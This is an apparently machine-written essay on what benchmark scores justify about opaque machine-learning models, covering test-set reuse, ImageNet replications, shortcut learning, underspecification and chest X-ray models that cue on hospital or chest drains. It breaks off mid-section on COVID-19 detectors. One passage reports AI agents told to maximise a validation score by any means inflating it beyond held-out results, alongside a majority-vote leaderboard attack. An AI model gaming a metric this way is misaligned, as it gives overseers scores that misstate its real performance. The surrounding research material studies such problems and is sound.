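# What benchmark scores justify about opaque machine-learning models, and why tests outside the training distribution may justify more

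## What does it mean to justify a model by its benchmark score?

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Researchers usually judge such a model by its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed prediction problem with a dataset, a scoring rule and, in most cases, a public ranking. Benchmarks began as an engineering tool, but medicine, meteorology, structural biology and sociology now use them too. Nobody can explain the inner workings of many top-ranked models, so people decide whether to rely on them mainly by their scores.

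CheXNet, a neural network that reads chest X-rays, is a typical case. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained it on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of more than 100,000 frontal images labelled for 14 diseases, and asked four practising radiologists to annotate a test set. The network had a higher F1 score for detecting pneumonia on that test set than the average radiologist. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are pneumonia with the share of pneumonia cases that are flagged. An extended version of the network beat the best earlier results on all 14 diseases.

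Nobody had to know how the network reads an X-ray to get this result, and the score itself served as the argument for the network. It is less obvious what the score justifies. A reader could take it as a reason to expect good results on more images from the same archive, as a reason to expect them in a different hospital, or as evidence that the network has learned to recognize signs of disease in the lung.

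### How a network learns, and why people cannot follow it

CheXNet has 121 layers. An X-ray enters the network as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own adjustable weights, adds the products, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer gives the probability of a disease. To train the network, a program feeds in a batch of images, measures how far the probabilities are from the correct labels, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this with new batches, going through the whole dataset many times. The network receives only images and labels, with no description of a diseased lung. In ChestX-ray14, the dataset used to train CheXNet, software extracted the labels from radiologists'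 written reports.

A low error on the training images proves little, because a network with enough weights can fit almost anything. As Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a deep network can even fit a sample of pure noise very well and then fail completely on the next sample. Researchers therefore keep some examples, called held-out data, out of training and use them only to score the model. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet to try it in several hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they put 70% of patients in the training group and 20% in the test group, and used the remaining 10% to choose settings such as when to stop training. They divided the data by patient rather than by image because the 112,120 images in ChestX-ray14 come from only 30,805 people, and a network trained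 on one X-ray of a patient may score better on another X-ray of that patient than on one of a new patient.

The training examples come from a population, called the training distribution, and reflect its particular correlations, such as those involving the patients' ages, the machine that took the picture, and how common the disease is. If researchers shuffle a dataset and split it in two, the held-out part provides a same-distribution test because it comes from the same population. An out-of-distribution test uses cases from a different population or a different kind of task. The philosopher William Whewell used the word "consilience" for success on a different kind of task when it supported a scientific theory.

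A small decision by a benchmark's makers can determine whether it tests models within or outside the training distribution. MNIST, a famous collection of handwritten digits, is derived from data from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to *Datasets*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, the original training digits came from 2,000 Census Bureau employees and the original test digits from 500 high-school students. The creators of MNIST mixed the two groups and split them again, which turned an out-of-distribution test into a same-distribution one.

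A model is opaque, in the sense used here, when people can read its weights but cannot follow how it reaches an answer. Anyone with a copy of CheXNet could print its millions of weights and, with enough time, repeat by hand the arithmetic that turns an X-ray into a probability. But the printout would not describe that arithmetic in terms a radiologist could assess, such as a visible gap between the lung and the chest wall. Training produced the weights through many small corrections, each of which reduced an error, and no designer gave them meanings. Opacity therefore depends on what people currently understand, and it can lessen as methods of analysis improve.

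### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) divides a predictive benchmark into four parts: a learning problem that specifies what the model must predict, a standard dataset with a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. In MNIST, for example, the problem is to identify the digit in a small greyscale image, and the metric is the share of images a model gets right (accuracy) or wrong (error). The leaderboard was originally a table on the website of Yann LeCun, one of the dataset's creators. In February 1999, the errors listed there ranged from 12.0% for a simple linear method to 0.7% for the best neural network. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, and researchers regard the problem as solved.

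Each part involves choices that affect what the score means. ChestX-ray14, for example, has a single label for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), whether or not a doctor has already treated it. A model's pneumothorax score is therefore an average over treated and untreated patients, who have very different needs, in whatever proportion the archive contained.

The meaning of a benchmark score also depends on the metric. Much of the work on chest X-rays uses the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which equals the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ordering yields 1. A high AUC means that, within one collection of images, the model is good at separating sick from healthy, whatever it uses to do so.

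### How the best score became the accepted argument

The practice of justifying a model by its benchmark score grew out of a collapse in funding. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired the committee whose 1966 report led the US government to stop funding machine translation research. Three years later he attacked speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal. He wrote that researchers built elaborate systems and learned nothing certain from them, and he called the work "an experience, not an experiment". Liberman wrote in the obituary *Fred Jelinek* (2010) that the letter did even more damage than the report.

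Liberman credits the solution to Jelinek's group at IBM, which from 1972 compared rival algorithms on stable training and test sets with a metric that a computer could calculate. Charles Wayne, who started a speech-recognition programme at the US defence research agency DARPA in 1986, adopted the idea and extended it to competition between research groups, all using the same training material, test material and automatic scoring. The first prototype of one shared dataset, TIMIT, came out on CD-ROM in December 1988. It held ten sentences from each of 630 speakers and already had the now-standard split into training and test data.

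This arrangement is the Common Task Framework. Wayne's first aim was to convince sceptics that the money would not go to the glamour and deceit that Pierce had complained about. Many researchers disliked the regular tests and felt that they were back in kindergarten. But the framework made it easy for newcomers to join, and it gave funders a curve of steady progress even when there was no product to show. Over several decades, a great many small improvements added up to usable speech recognition and translation, in Liberman's account without any major breakthrough.

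Outscoring the best previous method has since become the main way to justify a new machine-learning algorithm. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, call this the "iron rule" of machine learning. The rule puts almost no restriction on how a model earns its score. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, puts it as "Anything goes on the training set." This freedom helps explain the speed of progress, since researchers can compete without defending a theory of speech or vision. They have also never had to explain how their models work.

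The history is good evidence that held-out scores help a field choose between methods, but relying on a particular model in a particular place requires a further argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of that argument as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, I is the conclusion, and A stands for the additional assumptions needed to draw I from M(F). A more ambitious conclusion requires stronger assumptions and stronger evidence for them.

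### Three claims that rest on the same score

The most modest conclusion is a *performance claim*, that the model predicts well on the benchmark's population. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this a generalization inference, and statistics supports it directly if the held-out data are a large enough random sample that played no part in building the model. A *transfer claim* is that the model will also predict well elsewhere. It corresponds roughly to their extrapolation inference, from one benchmark to others. A *mechanism claim* is that the model succeeds by tracking what produces the phenomenon, here the disease itself. It has no close counterpart in their scheme, because their inferences from scores concern how well models predict, or could predict, rather than how they do it.

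Work that followed CheXNet shows that one of these claims can be true when another is false. Zech and colleagues applied the CheXNet procedure to images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had supplied ChestX-ray14, from Mount Sinai Hospital, and from a hospital network in Indiana. A model trained on images from the first two sources detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those sources, but its AUC fell to 0.815 on images from Indiana. The performance claim was therefore true of new images from the pooled population, but the claim that the model would do equally well in Indiana was false.

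In the pooled data, the hospital an image came from helped predict whether it showed pneumonia. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH, and a network could identify the hospital system from the image alone in more than 99.9% of cases. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on the same test set. The hospital of origin is an *artefact*, a feature that predicts the right answer in one dataset but has no stable connection with it elsewhere. A *shortcut* is a learned decision rule that relies on an artefact. Zech and colleagues could not establish everything that contributed to the drop, but when they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the internal score rose and the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

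The pooled model performed worse outside its home hospitals, but it was not worthless there. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana was still higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 of the models trained at a single hospital, although the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error overlap. Later work suggests that such drops are common. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports tests of several network designs across public X-ray collections. All of them did well on their own collection and consistently poorly on others, and the size of the drop depended more on the pair of collections than on the design.

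A transfer claim can also be true while the mechanism claim is false. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model released by Zech that reproduced CheXNet's procedure and results. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model's AUC for collapsed lung (pneumothorax) was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain.

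Doctors insert a drain after they have diagnosed a collapsed lung, so to the extent that the model relied on drains, it was detecting treatment. The score of 0.77 is still well above chance, so the model must have used something besides drains, and the mechanism claim fails only in part.

Unlike a model that relies on one hospital's pneumonia rate, a model that looks for drains can keep a good score on another hospital's archive, because drains are a common treatment for collapsed lungs. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports better performance on images with drains than on those without, both in the NIH collection and in CheXpert, a separate collection of 224,314 images. Testing on a second archive that shares the artefact is therefore a weak check on how the model reaches its answers, though it may be a fair check on performance in archives of that kind.

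The problem persists in newer models, though it may be smaller. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, studied a model trained on medical images and reports together. Using its image features to detect pneumothorax, they measured an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Even this gap is uncertain, because some of the drain labels came from software. Of five images the team inspected by eye, three were labelled "no drain" but showed one.

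How much a transfer claim is worth therefore depends on where the model will be used. A model that detects chest drains, which are used to treat pneumothorax, will look like a good pneumothorax detector in another archive full of treated patients. In an emergency department, the urgent cases are untreated patients with collapsed lungs, so the same model loses its best clue. A true mechanism claim wouldn't guarantee transfer either. A network that responded only to air around the lung could still fail on images from an unfamiliar scanner if the air looked different in them.

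## What does a good score establish on its own?

A performance claim rests on a count of the model's errors on held-out data, and probability theory limits how misleading that count can be. This is the best argument for benchmarks, and it applies to a network with billions of weights as much as to a simple formula.

### The held-out guarantee

The argument connects two quantities. The *empirical error* is a model's average error on the test set. For a model f and n test items with inputs xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ, it is

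R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer. If the metric is accuracy, ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so R̂(f) is the share of items the model gets wrong. The *expected error*, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], is the average over the whole population that the test items came from, including cases that nobody has collected. Researchers can measure only the empirical error, but a performance claim is about the expected error.

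Freiesleben and Zezulka name three conditions that together allow an inference from a model's average score on a test set to its average over the population. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out using them in training. The test items must be independent draws from a single distribution. The test set must also be large enough for the two averages to be close.

An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 shows how large is large enough. If each error lies between 0 and 1, then

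P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The probability that the measured error is off by ε or more therefore falls exponentially as the test set grows. To find the margin that holds with 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε, which gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n)

With 10,000 test items, the margin is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If a model gets 10% of those items wrong, its expected error lies between about 8.6% and 11.4%, provided its makers fixed the model before they saw the test set. With 1,000 items, the margin is 4.3 points.

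The guarantee extends to many models, with a margin that grows slowly as models are added. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives the general form, in which the probability that at least one of k scores is off by ε or more is at most k times the probability for a single score. The ln 40 in the margin therefore becomes ln(40k). With 10,000 test items, the margin grows from 1.4 points for one model to 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. All of the models must still be fixed in advance.

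The calculation uses only the size of the model's errors. When the metric is accuracy, the proof treats the model as a biased coin and the test set as n tosses. A pneumonia detector that recognizes the hospital and one that recognizes the disease get the same guarantee if they make equally many errors. The guarantee covers only the population the test items came from, because models with the same expected error there can behave differently elsewhere, a problem called underspecification.

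### When researchers use a test set again

Benchmarks in regular use seldom fully meet the independence condition. Researchers submit a model, see its score, change the model and submit it again, often for years. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that once a team changes a model in response to an earlier score, the model is no longer independent of the held-out data. This happens even if the test items stay secret.

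A simple attack shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a competitor submits 1,000 models that answer at random. The competitor reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50%, then builds a final model that gives the majority answer on each question. After the reversals, each random model scores about 50.4% on average. The majority vote combines these small advantages, so the final model gets about 60% of the test questions right, although it would get only 50% of new questions right. Its test score is about ten points too high, far more than the 2.3-point bound for a thousand models fixed in advance.

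*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) compares how fast a test set must grow to score k models to a given accuracy. If the models are fixed in advance, the test set has to grow only in proportion to log k. If developers choose each model after seeing the earlier scores, it has to grow in proportion to √k in the worst case, even when the organizers report scores in the best possible way. For a million models, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000.

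Ordinary research seems to stay far from this worst case. *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, after more than five years of heavy use and found no evidence that reuse had inflated the scores.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much tuning on the test set inflates scores. They trained 36,000 models on five image, signal and language tasks, and chose settings such as the learning rate using either separate validation data or the test set. Choosing on the test set raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, and by as much as 2.8 points on one language task. When every model was tuned on the test set, the best model stayed the best on all five tasks, and only two pairs of neighbours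 in the rankings swapped places. When only one model at a time was tuned this way, 18 of the 40 models moved up. The researchers tried settings at random, so someone who used each test result to choose the next settings could inflate a score further.

One explanation for why reuse does so little harm is that developers mostly respond to clear improvements on the best score so far, so most scores don't influence later models. Miller points out that competing models also make very similar predictions, and proves that this similarity gives extra protection. Bertran and colleagues propose that successful strategies are short. In their experiments, an AI agent improved a model using validation scores, and another agent condensed the strategy into at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fresh agent given only this note and the training data largely matched the original performance,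 so the success can't have depended on many details of the validation data. The researchers then gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result, and these gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short note.

Some of this protection may be weaker for current language models, whose leaderboards often report results on many tasks. A submission can then be the best in many different ways, so developers can adapt their models to more of the scores. Allouah and Duchi attacked four such benchmarks with a version of the majority-vote trick. The attacker's model came first on the reused test set but not on fresh data in 95% of trials when the leaderboard released task-by-task results, and in 49% when it released only new records in the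 overall score. These attacks were deliberate, and nobody knows how often normal development has a similar effect.

### The recreation of ImageNet

The best-known check on a heavily reused test set concerns ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes that was the central benchmark of computer vision in the 2010s. Its makers collected candidate images from sources such as Flickr and paid online workers to confirm that each image matched its label. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated this procedure as closely as they could to obtain 10,000 new test images, and ran existing models on them.

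Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model from 82.9% to 72.2%. The models' ranking hardly changed. On both test sets, ResNet-152, a widely used network, ranked 21st and AlexNet ranked 64th.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues divided the difference between the old and new errors into three parts:

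L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

Here S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the populations they came from. The term L_S − L_D is the effect of reusing the old test set, because it compares a model's error on those images with its error on D. L_D − L_D′ is the effect of any difference between the two populations, and L_D′ − L_S′ is sampling error. With 10,000 new images, sampling error could account for only about one point.

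Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones. If reuse had caused the drop, they should have lost more, because their developers had more previous scores to learn from. A model's new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each additional point on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. In the team's CIFAR-10 version of the experiment, each point corresponded to about 1.7. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to a subtle shift in the distribution, but they acknowledged that the pattern doesn't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

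They also showed how sensitive the scores were to the choice of images. Workers had judged whether each candidate image matched a class name, and the team recorded the share who said it did. This share averaged 73% in the main test set. When the team instead chose images with an average share of 85%, the drop in accuracy shrank to about 3 points. With an average of 93%, the models scored 2 points higher than on the original ImageNet. All three sets contained correctly labelled images from the same pool.

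Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the drop to this step. Recht's team had matched new images to old ones by the share of workers who accepted them, but with only about ten workers per image, that share was noisy. Flickr candidates were generally less clear than ImageNet's images, so a candidate's high share was more likely to be due to chance, and the new images chosen were on average less clear than the old ones they matched. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, the average share was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 points (±1.5) of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

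This correction supports the original diagnosis. It also shows how hard it is to draw from the same distribution twice, since a careful team tried to and still changed the population enough to lower every model's score by several points.

### Datasets that differ on purpose

Shirali and Hardt (2023) later changed the images deliberately. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, they kept ImageNet's classes but picked images from a huge web collection by their captions alone. Their dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of the classes. Models trained on ImageNet lost 5 to 12 percentage points of accuracy on it, and another 5 to 10 when common classes counted for more than rare ones. They attribute the loss to how ImageNet's makers selected images. Workers who can see a picture tend to keep stereotypical examples, whereas a caption contains little information about how typical the picture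 is. LAIONet's images were more varied within most classes, and the models did worse in the more varied classes.

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset of noisy web images, without human labelling, covering 1,000 classes that do not occur in ImageNet. They trained nine well-known network designs on it from scratch, allowing each the same amount of tuning. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. Their gains relative to AlexNet were also nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.99.

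Recht and colleagues, like Shirali and Hardt, tested already trained models on new images. For ImageNot, Salaudeen and Hardt trained existing designs from scratch, so their result is evidence that ImageNet helped researchers find good designs for image classifiers. It doesn't show that a model already trained on ImageNet will work on other images, which is what a hospital needs to know when it buys a trained network.

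### From ImageNet to image classification

In Freiesleben and Zezulka's scheme, going from an ImageNet score to the claim that a model is good at classifying images in general takes three inferences, and each needs its own assumptions.

Generalization is an inference from the measured error to the expected error on images like ImageNet's, under the three conditions given earlier. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider it well supported, although ImageNet's years of reuse remain a concern. Extrapolation is an inference from performance on ImageNet to performance on other image-classification benchmarks, and requires performance to stay similar when the images, classes or metric change. Conceptualization is an inference from benchmarks to the task itself, and requires the classes, images and metric to represent what people mean by classifying images.

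An absolute score on ImageNet can't be used to infer a model's accuracy on a different collection of images. Even on a close recreation of the ImageNet test set, an accuracy of 83% fell to 72%. Rankings mostly carry over, since models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on the recreated test set, on LAIONet and, after retraining, on ImageNot. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better more reliably than claims about how good any of them is.

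Conceptualization is plausible for ImageNet, but only within limits. About 20% of its images could reasonably have more than one label, yet each has only one. To allow for this, the ImageNet competition counted an answer as correct if the official label was among a model's five guesses. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, a model could get full marks by guessing "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", but no credit for naming two other kinds of schnauzer and a mailbox that was also in the picture.

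Even rankings do not always carry over to other datasets. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) reports that network designs later than VGG (2014) brought little or no improvement on four of six practical datasets. On those four, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy came with a gain of less than a twentieth of a point. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) compared 500 randomly chosen designs, each trained from scratch on every dataset. Designs that did well on ImageNet also did well on a dataset of insects but tended to do badly on the Powerline dataset. Rankings can also become less informative as scores rise. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found that accuracy on the original labels closely tracked accuracy on improved labels among the weaker half of models, but less closely among the stronger ones.

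### What first place is worth

Papers that introduce a new model often call it "state of the art", meaning better than all earlier ones. Many benchmarks now combine several tasks, and the usual evidence for the claim is a higher mean score across them. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined how much these means support, using ten public leaderboards for language, speech, images, video, tables and time series. On each, Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models, or all 14 where there were fewer, and asked three questions about the model with the better mean:

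- Is its average lead more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across tasks?
- Does it win on more than 60% of the tasks?
- Would someone have to remove more than 20% of the tasks to reverse the order?

In more than half of all pairs, the answer to at least one question was no. The share ranged from 39% on a language-model exam covering 57 subjects to 75% on a time-series leaderboard that scores models by squared error. Scoring the same time-series models on the same data by absolute error lowered the share to 62%, so part of the weakness came from the choice of metric. On the 57-subject exam, first and second place were 0.07 percentage points apart. The problem was worst among that exam's ten best models, where claims to be state of the art are most common, and using more subjects did not reduce it.

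The task-removal question is demanding because it lets a critic remove whichever tasks favour the winner most. A model fails on the 57-subject exam if removing 11 subjects can reverse the order, and on a leaderboard with eight datasets if removing one can, which is a more serious weakness. Oh argues that the thresholds are lenient by the standards of earlier statistical work, and reports that the share of fragile pairs on the 57-subject exam stayed above 30% when any one threshold was relaxed. A model that fails still has the best average, and Oh accepts that averages help people find good models. The objection is to inferring general superiority from a slightly higher average.

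Oh's findings are compatible with the stable rankings on ImageNot. The nine designs compared there were milestones from about a decade of research, and their ImageNet accuracies spanned 28 points. Claims to be state of the art usually concern models with similar scores, whose order changes much more easily. When Recht and colleagues recreated ImageNet, the first-place model fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, though both scored 72.2% on the new version.

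## How can a model score well for the wrong reason?

If two functions f and g give the same answer to every input that can occur in the tested population P, they make the same errors there. So R_P(f) = R_P(g), and no test set from P can distinguish them, however large it is. They may still disagree on every input outside P. The calculation of R_P does not include the process that produces the right answers. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) makes this point about scientific models in general.

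A score therefore can't show which mechanism a model uses, and sometimes the wrong one scores higher. Suppose a program must sort pictures of objects into two classes that people tell apart by shape. Some of the pictures are unclear, so a rule based on shape is right 85% of the time, wherever the pictures come from. In the benchmark, most objects in one class happen to be red and most in the other green, so a rule based on colour is right 95% of the time.

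| Population | Shape rule | Colour rule |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 85% | 95% |
| Colours assigned at random | 85% | 50% |
| Colour correlation reversed | 85% | 5% |

The colour rule scores ten points higher on the benchmark. With 10,000 test pictures, a lead that large isn't a sampling accident, so the performance claim for the colour rule is true.

A model that had learned both rules would score no better than one that had learned only the colour rule. Colour is right 19 times for every time it is wrong, and shape about 5.7 times. If the two rules make their errors independently, the odds are about 3.4 to 1 that colour is right when they disagree on a benchmark picture. The model would therefore score highest by following colour in every conflict, which gives the same answers as the colour rule alone. Following shape instead would lower the score to 85%.

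The colour rule is still the better choice in any population where colour matches the class more than 85% of the time. It becomes harmful in populations where colour matches less often, and a same-distribution test can't identify them.

### Shortcut learning

By 2020, researchers had described many failures of this kind under different names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that these failures were one problem. Some image classifiers, for example, recognized cows on grass but not on a beach. They also described rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by small differences in colour. Rats have poor colour vision, and these were using the smell of the paint instead.

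Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so at least three rules fit these images: one based on shape, one on location, and one on the number of white pixels. All three also work on held-out images from the same source. The network had learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other corners.

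Varying the size of the shapes would have exposed the pixel-counting rule but not the location rule. An out-of-distribution test eliminates only the rules that depend on what it changes. To choose a test that reveals a shortcut, someone has to suspect the shortcut or be lucky.

Training encourages shortcuts because it rewards any feature that separates the classes in the data, whether or not people would use that feature to define them. Networks trained on photographs rely heavily on texture, for instance, and a standard network classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. A larger dataset doesn't necessarily help, because many of these correlations are real, such as the fact that most cows stand on grass.

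The network's design also affects which rule it learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, could not have learned the location rule. A shape rule would have scored just as well as the location rule on the stars and moons, although it scored worse in the colour example. Something other than the score therefore determined which rule the network learned for the stars and moons.

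### Identical training, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied what happens when several rules score equally well. They distinguished this problem, underspecification, from structural failures such as the colour rule. In a structural failure, the best-scoring model has to use the artefact, so retraining should produce the same defect. When training is underspecified, a sound model can match the best score, but arbitrary details of training determine whether it produces that model or a worse one.

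One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. The number of infected people, I, changes according to

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

where N is the population, S is the number of people still susceptible, β is the rate of transmission, and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and I grows at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal only that difference. If β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, the rate is 0.2 per day. It is also 0.2 if β is 1.2 and D is 1 day. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but at the peak the first has about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second about 1.5%. In the team's simulations, the starting guess for D determined which forecast came out, and some forecasts of the peak were orders of magnitude apart. The equations themselves were correct, since the team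 had used them to generate the data.

The main experiments applied the same idea to large networks. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. The team also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection. It then ran "stress tests" on photographs severely altered by software and on ObjectNet, a set of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, both in percentage points.

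| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies had almost the same accuracy on the standard test, but their accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images. A copy's standard score was a poor predictor of its score on the altered photographs. But underspecification explains only a small part of the lost accuracy, because the average copy lost 56 points on pixelated images, while the copies typically differed from that average by two or three. BiT lost much less accuracy, but its copies varied more than ResNet-50's when the contrast changed.

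Medical models showed a similar pattern. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting weights for the final stage of training. The networks' AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new-camera test had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the extra variation was larger than the sample sizes would easily explain. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four familiar camera types but differed clearly in reliability on the new one.

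Simple models can be underspecified as well. The team built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. People tend to inherit certain variants together, and each model used a different selection of variants to represent these groups. The models did about equally well on British participants in a large medical database, but their performance varied widely on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135. Anyone can read the coefficients of a linear model, so opacity didn't cause this variation.

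Underspecification is easier to fix than a structural failure. If several models tie on the benchmark, their developers can pick the one that does best on a relevant stress test without lowering the benchmark score. Replacing the colour rule with the shape rule, by contrast, would lower the model's score by ten points and drop it from first place on the leaderboard.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

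The pneumonia detector that Zech and colleagues trained on pooled images from Mount Sinai and the NIH is close to a real case of the colour rule. Its AUC was 0.931 on the two sources together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images. Models trained only on Mount Sinai or only on NIH images scored 0.802 and 0.750 respectively on held-out images from the same source, so pooling the data hardly changed how well a network could tell sick from healthy patients in the same hospital.

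The pooled score was higher because of comparisons between hospitals. Given the two hospitals' pneumonia rates, about 73% of the sick-healthy pairs that determine the pooled AUC consist of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH. A network that identifies the hospital can rank these pairs correctly without using any information from the lungs.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but they varied how those cases were divided between the hospitals. They trained a network on each group.

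| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at home. As the hospital became a better predictor of the diagnosis, the home score rose and the Indiana score fell. The Indiana figures are uncertain by roughly ±0.1, so the exact size of each fall means little. But the rise at home is far too large to be chance, and it is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue.

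That cue may have included the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, responded strongly to them. But removing the tokens wouldn't have solved the problem. The team divided each image into 49 regions, and in NIH images an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

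Training and testing in a single hospital doesn't rule out such cues either. Another network could tell portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers discovered only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours.

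### COVID-19 and the position of the shoulders

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive and negative images from different sources, so a network could predict the diagnosis by recognising an image's source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on two datasets. The first combined 408 images from an online COVID-19 collection, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative images from ChestX-ray14. The second took both positive and negative images from the region around Valencia in Spain, and they expected it to have fewer artefacts.

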